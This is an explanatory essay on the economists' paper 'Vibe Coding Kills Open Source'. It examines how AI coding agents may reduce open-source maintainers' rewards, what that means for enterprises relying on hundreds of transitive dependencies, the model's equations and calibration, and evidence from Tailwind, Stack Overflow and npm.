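# Enterprise dependence on open source and the maintainer risk raised by "Vibe Coding Kills Open Source"

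## What the warning says and how firms depend on volunteer maintainers

Open-source software is code that anyone may use, change and share under its licence, usually without paying. Almost every company's software contains some of it, and many of the people who maintain it are unpaid. In *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*, published in January 2026, four economists (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) argue that when an AI agent picks and assembles open-source code for someone, that person no longer reads the documentation, reports faults or asks public questions, and that many projects earn their money or reputation through this contact. They conclude that where projects have no other source of reward, people will write and share less open-source software and its quality will fall, even though AI makes programming cheaper.

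"Vibe coding" means building software by telling an AI agent what one wants, while reading little or none of the code or the ready-made parts it uses. "Engagement" is the direct contact that the economists expect to shrink.

Miklós Koren, an economist at Central European University in Vienna and the paper's first author, told The Register, a technology news site, that he did not expect large projects to vanish overnight and thought that good ones could still thrive. He worried about new projects that never find their first users, and about the people behind moderately successful ones, who might lose heart. "The proverbial 'random person in Nebraska' may give up," he said. PC Gamer repeated his remarks in *'Vibe coding kills open source' claims new paper*.

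The allusion is to an xkcd webcomic that programmers have shared for years. It shows a tall, unstable pile of blocks labelled "all modern digital infrastructure". Much of the pile rests on one thin block near the bottom, labelled as a project that "some random person in Nebraska has been thanklessly maintaining" since 2003. The joke is about maintainers, the paid or unpaid people who review changes to a piece of software, fix its faults and release new versions.

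The cartoon fits the economists' argument less neatly than the quotation suggests. Nobody was paying attention to the Nebraskan before AI agents arrived, so the agents have little attention to take away. Koren and colleagues come close to conceding this in their list of limitations. They write that some packages are infrastructure, which a great deal of other software depends on but few people ever look at, while others are applications that users see and talk about. AI could affect the two quite differently, but in their model packages differ only in quality. A project that sells a paid product through its documentation pages has more to lose from losing readers than the Nebraskan's project does. If AI wears out the Nebraskan, it may well do so by adding to the work.

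### How the warning reached companies

The paper itself says little about companies as users of open source. That part of the story grew in the retelling.

PC Gamer's January article linked the argument to Tailwind Labs, the company behind a popular toolkit for styling web pages, which had laid off three employees and blamed AI. On 2 February, Hackaday, a site for hardware and software hobbyists, argued that AI agents tend to choose whatever was most common in their training data, which makes things harder for new projects. Its writer also doubted the economists' proposal that AI companies should pay projects according to use, because most of the money would go to a few famous ones.

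The same month, 404 Media's *Vibe Coding Is Killing Open Source Software, Researchers Argue* reported the thesis as something already under way and "happening faster than anyone predicted". This goes beyond the January paper, which offers a theoretical model, some descriptive figures and a conclusion that depends on how maintainers get their rewards. The paper's title partly invited this reading, though the economists say they mean it "not as a doom prophecy but as a call to action". 404 Media also asked who will produce the next Linux if the people behind small projects give up.

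The enterprise framing comes from TechCentral, a South African technology news site. On 18 February its reporter Nkosinathi Ndlovu wrote that the effects of vibe coding were "potentially exposing enterprises reliant on open-source software to risk". Ndlovu interviewed three people at Obsidian Systems and LSD Open, which sell open-source services to companies. Their views of the paper were mixed, and one flatly disputed that engagement is falling. Their firms profit when customers worry about support but lose business when customers abandon open source, so their commercial interests could bias their views in either direction. None of them described a customer that had come to harm, so the claim about enterprises is a reasonable inference from an economic model that does not include them.

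Whitacre (2026), writing from within the open-source community, replied in *Fueling Open Source with Vibes & Money* that the problem was real but that the economists had mistaken open source for a business model.

By July, the warning also covered the extra work AI creates for maintainers. Learner interviewed Koren for *After the vibe-code revolution, who's going to pick up the garbage*, a long article in the Financial Times's weekend magazine, and reported newer experiments by his group, in which packages that coding models often recommended gained downloads without gaining engagement. But most of the maintainers Learner spoke to complained instead that people were using AI to send them large numbers of proposed changes, few of them useful, and somebody had to read each one. This extra work is a separate problem from reduced reward, and a maintainer can have either without the other.

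### How a company comes to depend on people it has never heard of

Programmers seldom write all their own code. For common jobs, such as reading a date or fetching a web page, they install a package, which is a named unit of code that other software can use. Public registries host these packages, and npm (for JavaScript) and PyPI (for Python) are among the largest. The packages that a piece of software needs are called its dependencies.

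Suppose an insurer wants a web page where customers upload a photograph of a damaged car and get a receipt as a PDF. A developer or coding agent picks five packages, including one to run the web server, one to resize the photograph and one to produce the PDF. Each package lists other packages that it needs, and the installation program fetches those, then the packages they need, and so on until nothing is missing. If each of the five packages needs six others, each of those needs four more, and each of those needs two, the insurer ends up with 5 + 30 + 120 + 240 = 395 packages. Real lists overlap a good deal because many packages need the same small helpers, so the actual total would be lower, but still far more than five.

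The five are direct dependencies, which the developer or agent chose. The other 390 are transitive dependencies, which other packages brought in. Nobody at the insurer chose them, and quite possibly nobody there has read their names. Vibe coding can extend this ignorance to the five direct dependencies because, as Koren and colleagues point out, when an agent selects the packages, the human developer "may not know which upstream components were used".

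A firm that installs a package also depends on updates to it for as long as the software is in use. Phones, browsers and operating systems change, and code that ran well on last year's versions can break on this year's. Researchers and attackers also find security flaws in code that was thought to be sound. In each case, someone has to write a corrected version and release it on the registry. The registry allows only specific accounts to release new versions of a package, a permission known as publish rights. A small package may have only one such account, belonging to one person.

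The insurer thus relies on that person to be available when a fault turns up. It also needs the account to stay under an honest person's control, because whatever the account releases may enter the insurer's web page at the next update. Both are part of what security specialists call supply-chain risk, the chance that a firm is harmed by a fault, an attack or neglect in software it takes from others. A package is unattended if it is still in use but nobody who can release a fix responds to reports. A firm can run one for years without noticing, since the code keeps working until something around it changes.

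The insurer has no supplier in the ordinary sense. Open-source licences typically grant wide permissions and disclaim any warranty, so a company that installs a package gets the code but no promise of repair. Tim Mackey, who heads software supply-chain risk strategy at the security company Black Duck, said in Help Net Security's *Open-source security debt grows across commercial software* that an open-source project has no product manager and no support department to complain to. He said teams of fewer than five people maintain the vast majority of projects. This is an expert's estimate from an interview, with no count to support it, but it agrees with how maintainers describe the work.

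Curl, a tool for moving data between machines, runs in phones, cars, printers and televisions. Its maintainers estimate that people have installed its core component more than 20 billion times, and the project's website credits over 3,000 contributors. Daniel Stenberg, who created it, told Learner that he had long been the only person working on it full time and that everyone else was a volunteer. "I don't know exactly who is going to be around tomorrow," he said. Curl is still better off than many projects, because it is well known and has funding and plenty of willing helpers.

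Many maintainers work on open source as part of a paid job, at a company that uses the software or sells services around it, so "volunteer" doesn't describe all of them. Koren and colleagues cite a survey in which organisations contributed to open source mainly through their employees' working time. A typical company depends on some packages backed by a large employer and others maintained by one person in their spare time, and the installation process doesn't show which are which.

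### How much open source companies use

Learner reports that the Financial Times's own app depends on more than 2,000 packages. Black Duck's *Open Source Security and Risk Analysis* (2026) gives a broader count, pooling the results of 947 audits of commercial codebases between November 2024 and October 2025. A codebase here means all the code a customer submitted.

| Measure in Black Duck's audits | 2026 edition | 2025 edition |
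|---|---|---|
| Codebases containing open source | 98% | 97% |
| Mean open-source components per application | 1,180 | 911 |

Transitive dependencies made up 64% of the open-source components in a typical codebase. For an application with the mean number of components, that is roughly 750 that its developers did not choose directly.

These figures come from Black Duck, which sells tools and audits for finding open source in company software and gains when the problem looks big. Its sample leans towards software companies, which supplied 415 of the 947 codebases, and towards firms with a special reason to look, such as a merger or a regulator's demand. The mean of 1,180 components probably also overstates the ordinary case. Black Duck gives no median for components, but the mean number of files per codebase was about 84,500 and the median about 21,700, so a few very large codebases pull the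 averages up. An ordinary company application might well contain several hundred components. This hardly affects the warning, because several hundred is already more than anyone can track by hand.

Even the lists that companies keep are probably incomplete. A software bill of materials, or SBOM, is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software, and the quick way to make one is to read the files in which a project declares its dependencies. Automated methods of that sort found 84% of the open-source components in Black Duck's audits. The auditors found the remaining 16% only by deeper analysis, such as matching fragments of code that someone had copied in by hand or that an AI assistant had reproduced. Black Duck's "component" therefore covers more than "package" does, including some code that never came from a registry.

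Most writers on the economic value of open source cite a 2024 Harvard Business School study by Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou. TechCentral repeats the study's estimates that open source is worth $8.8 trillion and that firms would have to spend 3.5 times as much on software if it did not exist. The $8.8 trillion is the value to users, assuming each firm had to produce its own replacement for the open-source software it uses. Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou estimate separately that writing the same widely used code once would cost about $4.15 billion, roughly one two-thousandth as much. The gap arises because one person's package can serve many firms at no extra cost.

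Neither figure measures what companies would lose if maintainers gave up, because both are based on the code being gone. When a maintainer stops, the code normally stays available, the licence still holds, and every copy keeps running, but the upkeep ends. A firm's loss would be the cost of doing that upkeep itself or switching to something else, plus any damage that occurs before then, and this can't be calculated from the $8.8 trillion figure.

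### Four links between a tired maintainer and a damaged firm

For the warning to come true for a company, several things have to happen in turn:

1. Maintainers' rewards fall, or their work grows.
2. Some of them stop.
3. Packages that firms use go unattended as a result.
4. Harm reaches the firm.

Each link can fail independently. Rewards from engagement may fall for maintainers who don't depend on them because an employer pays them or they enjoy the work. Maintainers may also lose income or become exhausted, yet continue out of pride or a sense of duty. Zorz (2026), in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, reports such exhaustion from a Linux Foundation survey.

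If some maintainers do stop, their packages may not matter to anyone. Koren and colleagues count 840,419 JavaScript code repositories published as npm packages, but only 392,828 projects that any other project has ever depended on. If a maintainer left one of the rest, usually nobody would notice. If a widely used package loses its maintainer, a colleague with publish rights may take over, or a company that needs the code may hire someone to look after it. An unmaintained package can also cause no harm in an application for years if nobody finds a serious fault in it, or the firm may spot the problem early and replace the package.

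Harm can also occur without the third link. A weary maintainer may give publish rights to a helpful stranger, or lose control of the account to a thief, and harm can follow even while the package looks more active than ever.

The danger is usually remote for any single package, but the dependency counts in the previous section make it less remote for a whole application. Suppose, for illustration, that one package in a thousand loses its last active maintainer in a given year. A firm with five dependencies could ignore that risk. An application with 1,180 would have about one such loss a year on average, and if the losses were independent, the chance of at least one in a given year would be roughly 70%. They are not quite independent, because one person often maintains several packages, so losses would occur in fewer years but with more packages affected in each. Evidence is needed to establish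 whether the true rate is anywhere near one in a thousand and whether AI is raising it.

The paper provides limited evidence because it models only the first part of this chain. Developers in the model decide whether to write a package and then whether to share it as open source, and fewer of them do either when the reward per user falls. That covers the reward half of the first link and something close to the second. The model does not include a growing maintenance burden, though the economists mention AI-written fault reports in passing. It also leaves out maintainers who abandon packages that others already use, as Koren's Nebraskan would. The economists list the lack of a separate enterprise software sector among the model's limitations, so it contains no firm of the kind TechCentral had in mind, with an old application, a thousand components and customers waiting.

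## The economic model of how AI use could shrink open source

Koren and colleagues adapted a type of international trade model to study how lost attention affects the supply of software. In those models, firms make goods of differing quality, and only the better firms find it worth paying the cost of selling abroad. Their version replaces the firm's decision about whether to export with a developer's decision about whether to share software. Koren told Learner that the analogy works even though open source often involves little money, because "every developer wants their package to be popular".

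### Building a package and deciding whether to share it

A developer pays a cost, Φ, to design, build and test a piece of software. She learns its quality, q, only afterwards, and then chooses whether to keep it to herself or release it as open source. Releasing it costs a further τ for packaging, documentation and maintenance. Each user is worth π to her through reputation, job offers, consulting work and sales of paid extras. She releases the software if its users together are worth at least τ to her.

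If sharing a PDF package takes €2,000 worth of its author's time and each user is worth an average of 50 cents to her, she needs 4,000 users to break even. If that average drops to 15 cents, she needs more than 13,000.

Project quality varies widely in the model, from a minimum of 1. The chance that a project turns out better than x is x^(−γ). Koren and colleagues set γ at 3, so one project in eight has a quality above 2 and one in a thousand above 10. Users have different needs, so they don't all pick the best package, but better packages attract more of them. The number of users is proportional to q^σ, where q is the package's quality and σ measures how readily people swap one package for another. At the paper's σ of 1.5, a package has about 2.8 times as many users as a package with half its quality.

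These pieces are enough to show how many packages developers will share. Each user picks one package, and the total number of users never changes. Koren and colleagues set that total at 1, so all users together are worth π. The worst package that anyone shares earns exactly τ, since its author gains nothing either way. With γ at 3 and σ at 1.5, the average shared package earns twice as much as the worst one. The number of shared packages, m_s, is therefore the total reward divided by 2τ:

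m_s = π / (2τ)

The general formula has γ/(γ − σ) in place of the 2. Neither version includes the cost of building. If AI lowers that cost, developers start more projects, each project faces more competition, and a project must be better to be worth sharing. In the model these effects cancel exactly, so lowering the cost of building doesn't increase the number of shared packages.

Sharing costs use up half of the total reward. Developers go on starting projects until the other half only just covers what they spend on building, which fixes the number of developers who build, m:

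m = π / (2Φ)

Koren and colleagues call this number "entry". Some of these developers don't share what they build because its quality falls below the sharing threshold, q₀. Software that attracts no outside interest is even more common in practice. Of about 125 million repositories on GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code, the economists count only 10.32 million that ever received a star, GitHub's version of a bookmark.

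### How packages make other packages cheaper

Developers build new software partly out of existing packages, so Φ depends on how good the existing ones are. The usefulness of the whole stock, U, rises with the average quality of shared packages, q̄, with their number, and with a productivity factor, u, which equals 1 when there is no AI:

U = q̄ × u × m_s^(1/σ)

The number of packages matters because a wider choice gives each person a better chance of finding one that fits. U also measures user welfare, because the model assumes developers and other users value packages in the same way.

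The cost of building software is proportional to U^(−β), where U is the usefulness of the existing stock of software and β is the contribution of that stock, rather than human labour, to making new software. With β at one third, doubling U cuts the cost by about 21%. Cheaper building attracts more developers, their competition raises the threshold for sharing, and average quality rises with it. Better packages then make building cheaper again. Each round is smaller than the last, so the process settles, but the total effect is larger than the initial change. A 1% rise in the reward per user eventually raises entry by 1.25%, and a fall reduces entry in the same way.

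### When users go through an agent

Once a user has picked a package, she either uses it directly, reading its documentation and perhaps finding the paid version, or leaves the work to an AI agent. Write ζ for how productive a package is through an agent compared with direct use, so that at ζ = 1 they are equally good. Write θ for how readily people switch between the two. The share of use that goes through agents, v, is then

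v = ζ^θ / (1 + ζ^θ)

When the agent is as productive as direct use (ζ = 1), it accounts for half of all use, whatever the value of θ. If θ is 3, an agent that is 20% less productive still accounts for 34% of use because some people prefer it anyway, and one that is a third more productive accounts for 70%.

Having the option of an agent makes every package more useful on average. The productivity factor rises from 1 to u = (1 − v)^(−1/θ), which at v = 0.7 and θ = 3 comes to about 1.49. This is the good news in the model. The bad news is the rule for the developer's reward. Writing π̄ for the reward per user before AI, Koren and colleagues assume

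π = π̄ (1 − v)

In the model, someone who uses a package through an agent is therefore worth nothing to its maintainer. "Vibe Coding Kills Open Source" calls this the "traditional business model", and its pessimistic conclusions depend mostly on it. The paper supports this assumption mainly with figures on Tailwind's documentation and on the question site Stack Overflow. Those figures are evidence of how engagement has changed, but they can't establish that agent users are worth nothing to every kind of maintainer.

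### More software at first, less later

The model gives opposite results depending on who uses AI agents. In what Koren and colleagues call the short run, developers build with AI while everyone else still reads documentation and visits project pages, so the reward per user stays the same. Building software takes less work, more developers start projects, and the average quality of shared packages rises. In the long run, ordinary users also turn to agents, and the reward per user falls.

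These are the values the economists use:

| Symbol | What it measures | Value | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| β | Contribution of existing software to new software | 1/3 | Studies of production in technology firms |
| γ | How quickly high quality becomes rare | 3 | GitHub stars |
| σ | How readily users swap packages | 1.5 | A study of video games and console sales |
| θ | How readily users swap direct use for an agent | 3 or 4 | Experiments with AI coding assistants |

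In the long-run case with θ at 3 and v at 0.7, the reward per user falls to 30% of its old level, and the number of shared packages falls with it by the same proportion. The smaller choice of packages multiplies usefulness by 0.45 (0.30 raised to the power 1/σ), while the agents multiply it by 1.49, leaving it at 67% of its old level. Fewer developers then compete, which lowers average quality by about 5%, and user welfare ends at 64%. Because packages are less useful, building a new one costs 16% more than before AI. Entry is proportional to the reward divided by the cost of building, so it drops to 0.30/1.16, or 26%.

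| Percentage of the level before AI | Short run: only developers use AI | Long run: 70% of all use goes through agents |
|---|---|---|
| Reward per user | 100 | 30 |
| Developers who build | 116 | 26 |
| Shared packages | 100 | 30 |
| Average quality | 105 | 95 |
| Cost of building | 86 | 116 |
| User welfare | 105 | 64 |

A 16% rise in the cost of building is hard to believe, given what coding agents can now do. It arises because AI in this model only makes existing packages easier to use and doesn't change the price of human labour, the other ingredient of new software. If AI cut that price to about a sixth, entry would recover completely even with the reward at 30% of its original level. The number of shared packages would still be at 30%, because the cost of building doesn't affect it.

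*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) suggests that a cut that large is unlikely. It estimates an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, and a value that far below 1 means that more AI effort helps little without more human effort. The paper also finds that new apps increased moderately across four large app marketplaces, but total use did not. This resembles the model's short run, in which more people build for an audience that isn't growing, and gives some support to the model's assumption of a fixed number of users. That assumption matters because if agents brought in enough newcomers to raise total use to 3.3 times its earlier level, a project could lose 70% of its share of direct use and still have as many direct users as before. However, app stores are quite different from package registries, and downloads of some packages have grown.

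The choice of v matters more than any of the values in the table. Koren and colleagues offer 0.7 as an illustration, not an estimate. *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of 128,018 GitHub projects, found traces of coding agents in 22% to 29% of them by late February 2026, and the share was still rising. These figures give only a rough idea of v, because a trace can be a single change and shows that a project's own developers used an agent, which is closer to the short-run case. With v at 0.25, the long-run equations leave 75% of the shared packages, 72% of entry and 90% of user welfare. At 0.9, only 10% of the packages remain. When Koren and colleagues write that open source "cannot survive widespread AI adoption", they describe the limit as v approaches 1, and in the model some of it survives at any lower share.

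### Which conclusions depend on the borrowed numbers

Whatever the values of β, γ, σ and θ, the number of shared packages falls in proportion to the reward. User welfare is more delicate. In the long run it is (1 − v) raised to the power

(1/σ − 1/θ) / (1 − β/γ)

which comes to 0.375 with the paper's values. The power is positive, and users lose, only if θ is larger than σ. In words, people must find it easier to switch between direct use and an agent than to switch between packages. If σ were the larger of the two, agents would leave users better off even with most of the packages gone.

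Koren and colleagues assume that θ is larger than σ, which is reasonable because an agent and a person who use the same package get the same functions, while two different packages rarely do quite the same thing. No one had measured either number for open source. They took σ from a study of how the variety of video games affected demand for consoles, and they treat 1.5 as an upper bound because packages are probably harder to swap than games. A lower σ or a higher θ makes the outcome worse for users. With θ at 4, welfare ends at 57% instead of 64%.

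The figure for γ comes from GitHub stars, which record interest more than use, and the two can differ widely. In *ADK Arena* (2026), a comparison of software kits for building AI agents, MetaGPT had 67,500 stars but only 42,000 downloads a month, while Anthropic's kit had 3,300 stars and 103.8 million downloads a month. However, γ has little influence on the results. The economists estimate γ/σ at 1.08 from all starred projects and at a little over 2 from the most popular ones, and use 2. Using 1.08 instead lowers long-run user welfare only from 64% to 60%.

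### How far maintainers' rewards could fall

AI makes software less work to build, so developers can accept some loss of reward and still start as many projects as before. In Koren and colleagues' model, a 1% fall in the reward per user reduces entry by 1.25%, while a 1% rise in the productivity factor u increases it by only 0.375%. Productivity must therefore rise by about 3.3% to make up for each 1% of lost reward. With v at 0.7, agents raise u by 49%, which offsets a fall in the reward to 1.49^(−0.3), or 89% of its old level. Maintainers can lose about 11% of the reward per user before entry drops, but under the traditional business model they lose 70%.

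The economists then split a maintainer's income into two parts. A share α doesn't depend on how people use the package, for example a foundation grant or a company licence. The rest depends on use, and each agent user contributes less than a direct user by a fraction ρ. The reward compared with its old level is then

π/π̄ = 1 − (1 − α)ρv

If agent users contribute nothing, ρ is 1. Keeping the reward at 89% with v at 0.7 then requires (1 − α) to be at most 0.16, so at least 84% of income must be independent of how people use the software. If all income depends on how people use it, each agent user must bring in at least 84% of what a direct user does. Under other calibrations, the 84% threshold rises to 88% with θ at 4 and falls to 72% with β at two thirds, which the economists consider a plausible upper limit.

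Readers could easily take the 84% for the point at which open source starts to fail. It is the point at which fewer developers start projects than before. Putting other values of α into the same equations, with agent users still contributing nothing, gives a more varied picture:

| Income that does not depend on use (α) | Developers who build | Shared packages | User welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 26 | 30 | 64 |
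| 35% | 54 | 55 | 100 |
| 50% | 68 | 65 | 114 |
| 84% | 100 | 89 | 144 |
| 100% | 116 | 100 | 157 |

The last three columns are percentages of the level before AI, at v = 0.7. Users break even when about 35% of maintainers' income is independent of use, because the agents' help makes up for the narrower choice of packages. With θ at 4, the break-even point is 48%. But the number of shared packages is already down by 11% at the well-known 84%, and it stays at its pre-AI level only if the reward doesn't fall at all. A policy-maker who cares about users would therefore draw quite different conclusions from this model than one who cares about the number of projects.

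It is unclear how close maintainers are to any of these levels. Koren and colleagues write that company and foundation funding "falls well short" of 84% in many parts of open source, and their footnote refers to an earlier section for the composition of income. That section cites a market-research estimate that large enterprises accounted for over 69% of the market for open-source services in 2022. This figure measures large enterprises' share of spending on services, not the fraction of an ordinary maintainer's reward that is safe from agents. That fraction would be hard even to define for the many maintainers who earn no money from their work.

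The last case also shows how narrow π is, because in the model everyone's reward rises in proportion to the number of users. Bleasel (2026), in *The value of open source*, distinguishes people who publish code to build a company from those who want to look like contributors and those who do it for love and expect nothing back. A developer who enjoys publishing her work would behave as if τ were lower, and if the pleasure exceeded τ, she would share whatever she made. The more such people there are, the less the agents can shrink open source.

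### Where the text and the equations disagree

In their introduction, Koren and colleagues write that vibe coding "raises the quality threshold for sharing" in the long run while average quality falls. This is impossible in their model because average quality is always the same multiple of the threshold, about 1.6 with the paper's values. In the long-run case, both fall by about 5%.

The introduction describes what would happen if the reward fell by 70% before anyone had time to react. With the same number of developers, only better projects would cover the cost of sharing, and the threshold would rise by about 49%. But then fewer developers start projects. The remaining ones face less competition for users, and by the time entry has dropped to 26%, the threshold is slightly below where it began. A developer who finishes a project is then 16% more likely to share it than before AI, so the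 shrinkage comes entirely from people who never start one.

The paper makes a similar error about τ, the cost of sharing. The text says entry rises as τ increases, but the accompanying formula gives a negative number (−0.125 with the paper's values), so doubling τ would reduce entry by about 8%. Neither error affects the main results, which follow correctly from the equations, but AI may be changing τ considerably.

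Later versions seem to keep the same economic model. The Centre for Economic Policy Research, a network of economists, published a version by Koren and colleagues in February 2026 with the same abstract. By July the work included experiments with six coding models, but the conclusion Learner quotes from it was already in the January text.

### When AI changes the cost of sharing

Koren and colleagues hold τ constant. But the number of shared packages is π/(2τ), so it depends on τ as much as on the reward. If agents cut τ by 70%, that would offset a 70% loss of reward and leave the number of packages unchanged. If they doubled τ, that would halve the number of packages, on top of any reduction from lost reward.

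Maintainers report that AI agents have both eased and increased their work. In *AI made open source fun again*, Balter (2026) describes a 15-year-old plugin for the publishing system WordPress that he had been neglecting because catching up took more effort than ignoring it. Agents now do the chores, he reads every change they make, and he enjoys the work again. Jorge Castro of the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which supports open-source projects, uses agents to run the Bluefin project. He told Biberovic (2026), in *You will be busier by a lot*, that shipping faster makes more work for maintainers. These are two individual experiences, and both may be accurate for their own projects. Agents can clear the backlog of chores in a neglected plugin, but a busy project already has more changes than its maintainers can review.

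The npm registry offers a rougher test. In the model, the number of shared packages stays the same in the short run and falls in the long run. Socket's *AI Has Taken Over Open Source* (2026) reports that the number of new npm packages per month had more than doubled by May. Socket, which sells tools for checking packages, attributes the increase to AI because the use of em dashes in new packages had risen above 30%, compared with the 5% or so it would expect from human authors. Punctuation is reasonable evidence for the cause of an increase this large, although it is weak evidence about any one package.

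This appears to contradict the prediction, but the two can be reconciled. The long run may not have arrived yet. A registry also accepts packages that no one will use, whereas developers in the model publish only what will attract enough users to repay the effort. Koren and colleagues connect their short-run result with "AI slop", the worthless AI-written code that people push to public repositories, and count it as unshared even though anyone can see it. Perhaps the most natural explanation is that τ has fallen sharply for people who don't intend to maintain what they publish. An agent writes the documentation, publishing takes a minute, and they do no upkeep. In the model, a lower τ produces many more packages and a lower quality threshold. A company choosing among these packages would want to know which developers had skipped maintenance, but τ doesn't separate maintenance from everything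 else it covers.

### Why the results don't translate into a firm's risk

The model leaves out abandonment because its developers pay the full cost of maintenance when they release a package and make no decisions afterward. The fall to 30% comes from comparing a world without agents to one in which 70% of use goes through them, after both have settled. It doesn't mean that 70% of the components in today's applications will lose their maintainers.

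A small change to the model gives some idea of what abandonment might look like. Suppose τ were a yearly bill, the same for every package, and the reward fell by 70% before any developers entered or left. Maintainers of the least-used 70% of packages, which had accounted for about 45% of all use, would no longer cover their costs. Users of those packages would move to the surviving 30% at no cost, because the model assumes they can always switch. An insurer with a ten-year-old claims system can't do that, and the expense of switching is a large part of its risk. The exercise is too pessimistic, however, in assuming that every maintainer works only for the reward and stops as soon as it no longer covers costs.

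Real developers can also close their source after sharing it. Bleasel reports that Cal.com, which makes appointment-booking software, did so in April 2026. He mentions this alongside the worry that someone could use an AI agent to rebuild a public project as a competitor within a week. That worry gives a company a reason not to share even if every user still visits its website and reads its documentation, so the model may understate how far commercial projects will withdraw from open source.

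Users in the model must always choose a shared package and can't ask an agent to write the code from scratch. In reality, they increasingly can do this for a short function that formats dates, so losing a package of that kind would do a company little harm. A newly generated cryptography library would be a poor replacement, because such libraries need years of expert scrutiny.

The model gives each package a single quality number that never changes after release, so a package can't develop a security fault in its fifth year or break when a browser changes. Packages also don't depend on specific other packages. Instead, new software is cheaper to build when there are more packages and their average quality is higher. If one package disappeared, its users would switch to others and hardly notice.

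This is why the economists' concession that AI may affect little-seen infrastructure packages differently matters so much to companies. A popular charting package, for example, might install a small helper for parsing numbers. The charting package's direct users read its documentation and ask questions about it, so if 70% of them turn to agents, its maintainers' reward falls under the reward rule. The helper's maintainer, like the Nebraskan in the cartoon, never had those users' attention. Agents don't change his reward, if he has one, because it comes from an employer, a grant or his own satisfaction.

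The helper may therefore be safer than the charting package as far as the reward is concerned. But if its maintainer does stop, the consequences are worse. Every application that includes the charting package also includes the helper, and firms can't easily replace the helper because the charting package lists it as a dependency. They have to wait for the charting package's maintainers to act, or alter that package and maintain their own copy. Since transitive dependencies outnumber direct ones in a typical application, most of the packages a firm relies on are more like the helper than the charting package.

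The model leaves out the enterprise software sector, which would also earn its money differently. Koren and colleagues explain that the model's final user resembles a programmer who assembles a one-off tool for a single client or an internal task, whereas a company that sells the same product to many customers can charge for access whether or not anyone reads the documentation.

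## Whether maintainers are losing attention and income

Tailwind CSS has gained users while the company behind it, Tailwind Labs, has lost most of its revenue. "Vibe Coding Kills Open Source" relies on Tailwind more than on any other project to make its case. The toolkit is free, and Tailwind Labs earns its money from Tailwind Plus, a collection of ready-made page components and templates sold for a one-time payment. The company promotes Plus on the project's website and documentation pages, so programmers who look up how to use the toolkit also see the paid product.

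Koren and colleagues quote Adam Wathan, who created Tailwind, as saying in January 2026 that traffic to the documentation had fallen by about 40% since early 2023, "despite Tailwind being more popular than ever", and that revenue was "down close to 80%". The company behind Tailwind laid off three of its four engineers that month. Koren and colleagues also chart weekly npm downloads of Tailwind, which rise while the number of public questions about it falls.

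Tailwind's revenue fell more than the paper's model would predict from its loss of traffic. The model makes a project's income proportional to direct use, so a 40% fall in visits should have left the company with 60% of its revenue. It kept about 20%, which means each remaining visit brought in about a third as much as before. This comparison is rough because Wathan gave a starting date for the traffic figure but not for the revenue figure. The most likely reason for the gap is that a coding agent can now write a pricing table or a login form on request, and Tailwind Plus sells things of that kind. Tailwind Plus also needs a constant supply of new customers because people pay for it only once, and it may have been running short of them anyway.

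Tailwind's losses are therefore a poor guide to what other projects will lose. A project that sells hosting or support through its documentation might lose 40% of its visitors and only about 40% of its new business, because an agent can't easily replace a running server and the person on call for it.

Some people in the industry doubt that AI is to blame. Wilkie told LeadDev, a publication for software engineering managers, that AI is an excuse for not building a successful business, and that open-source companies often failed before AI arrived. That is a good reason not to blame AI for every closure, but Tailwind Labs had a product that sold and then stopped selling while its user base grew. Jono Bacon, who runs the consultancy Stateshift, told LeadDev that projects can still find an audience through social networks, events and YouTube. They probably can, but somebody has to make the videos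 and travel to the events, whereas readers used to come to the documentation without that extra work.

Within days of Wathan's disclosure, Google's AI Studio team and the hosting company Vercel, both of which offer AI tools that build web pages, announced that they would sponsor Tailwind. Sponsorship doesn't depend on who reads the documentation, so in the economists' model it counts towards the share of income that is safe from agents. But Tailwind is very well known and Wathan's announcement was very public. The maintainer of a small date-parsing library could quit for lack of income without any potential sponsor hearing of it.

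Koren and colleagues write about "sustaining" open source, but Whitacre says in *Fueling Open Source with Vibes and Money* that Tailwind Labs "subsidizes" Tailwind CSS, because the company and the project are separate. The layoffs reduced the subsidy, but the toolkit, its licence and its users remained. A firm whose web pages rely on Tailwind has lost some of the work of paid engineers, which it had been getting for free.

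### The disappearance of public questions

New questions on the question site Stack Overflow peaked at about 207,000 a month in March 2014. The monthly figure for 2022 was 112,934. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, count 986 in September 2026.

The number of questions on Stack Overflow was falling long before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. It fell by 36.7% between 2017 and 2022, or about 9% a year. At that rate, the site would still have received roughly 77,000 questions in September 2026. The decline became much steeper after 2022, and AI is by far the most plausible cause.

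The best causal evidence covers only the beginning of that period. Koren and colleagues cite a 2024 study by del Rio-Chanona and others, which found that activity on Stack Overflow fell by about 25% within six months relative to similar sites whose users had limited access to ChatGPT. The comparison accounts for the older decline reasonably well, since a general loss of interest in question sites would have affected both groups. It doesn't show how much of the later fall was due to AI, and people also have less reason to return to a site with few new answers. Learner reports that the share of questions receiving a response has halved from about 80%.

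This evidence also concerns chatbots more than vibe coding. A programmer who asked ChatGPT a question in 2023 had usually chosen the package herself and was reading the code. She may still have visited the project's website and reported faults to its maintainers. Public questions began to decline before agents were picking packages for people, so we can't use that decline to measure what happens when they do.

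It is also unclear how much a maintainer loses when programmers ask fewer questions on Stack Overflow. Other programmers typically wrote the answers. Still, a maintainer who sold consulting could find clients there, and employers and other developers could see from a popular tag that a project mattered. A maintainer with nothing to sell might even welcome fewer beginners' questions. The chart of Tailwind questions adds little evidence, because questions about almost everything were declining on the site at the same time.

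Maintainers also lose information, which is a less visible loss. Johannes Wachs, who has studied the site's decline, told Learner that people still have this kind of conversation, but now in private, and that OpenAI and Anthropic learn a lot from their users. If a thousand people misunderstand the same setting in a package, the AI company can see all of their conversations, while the maintainer may see none.

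The same change also affects other people whose income depends on programmers' attention. Josh Comeau, who sells web-development courses from Montreal, told Learner that enrolments in his newest course were a third of the level at earlier launches, and that others in his trade had seen similar declines. He earns his living by teaching rather than maintaining packages, but his difficulty resembles Tailwind's, because a chatbot both keeps people away from the place where he sells his courses and gives them a free substitute.

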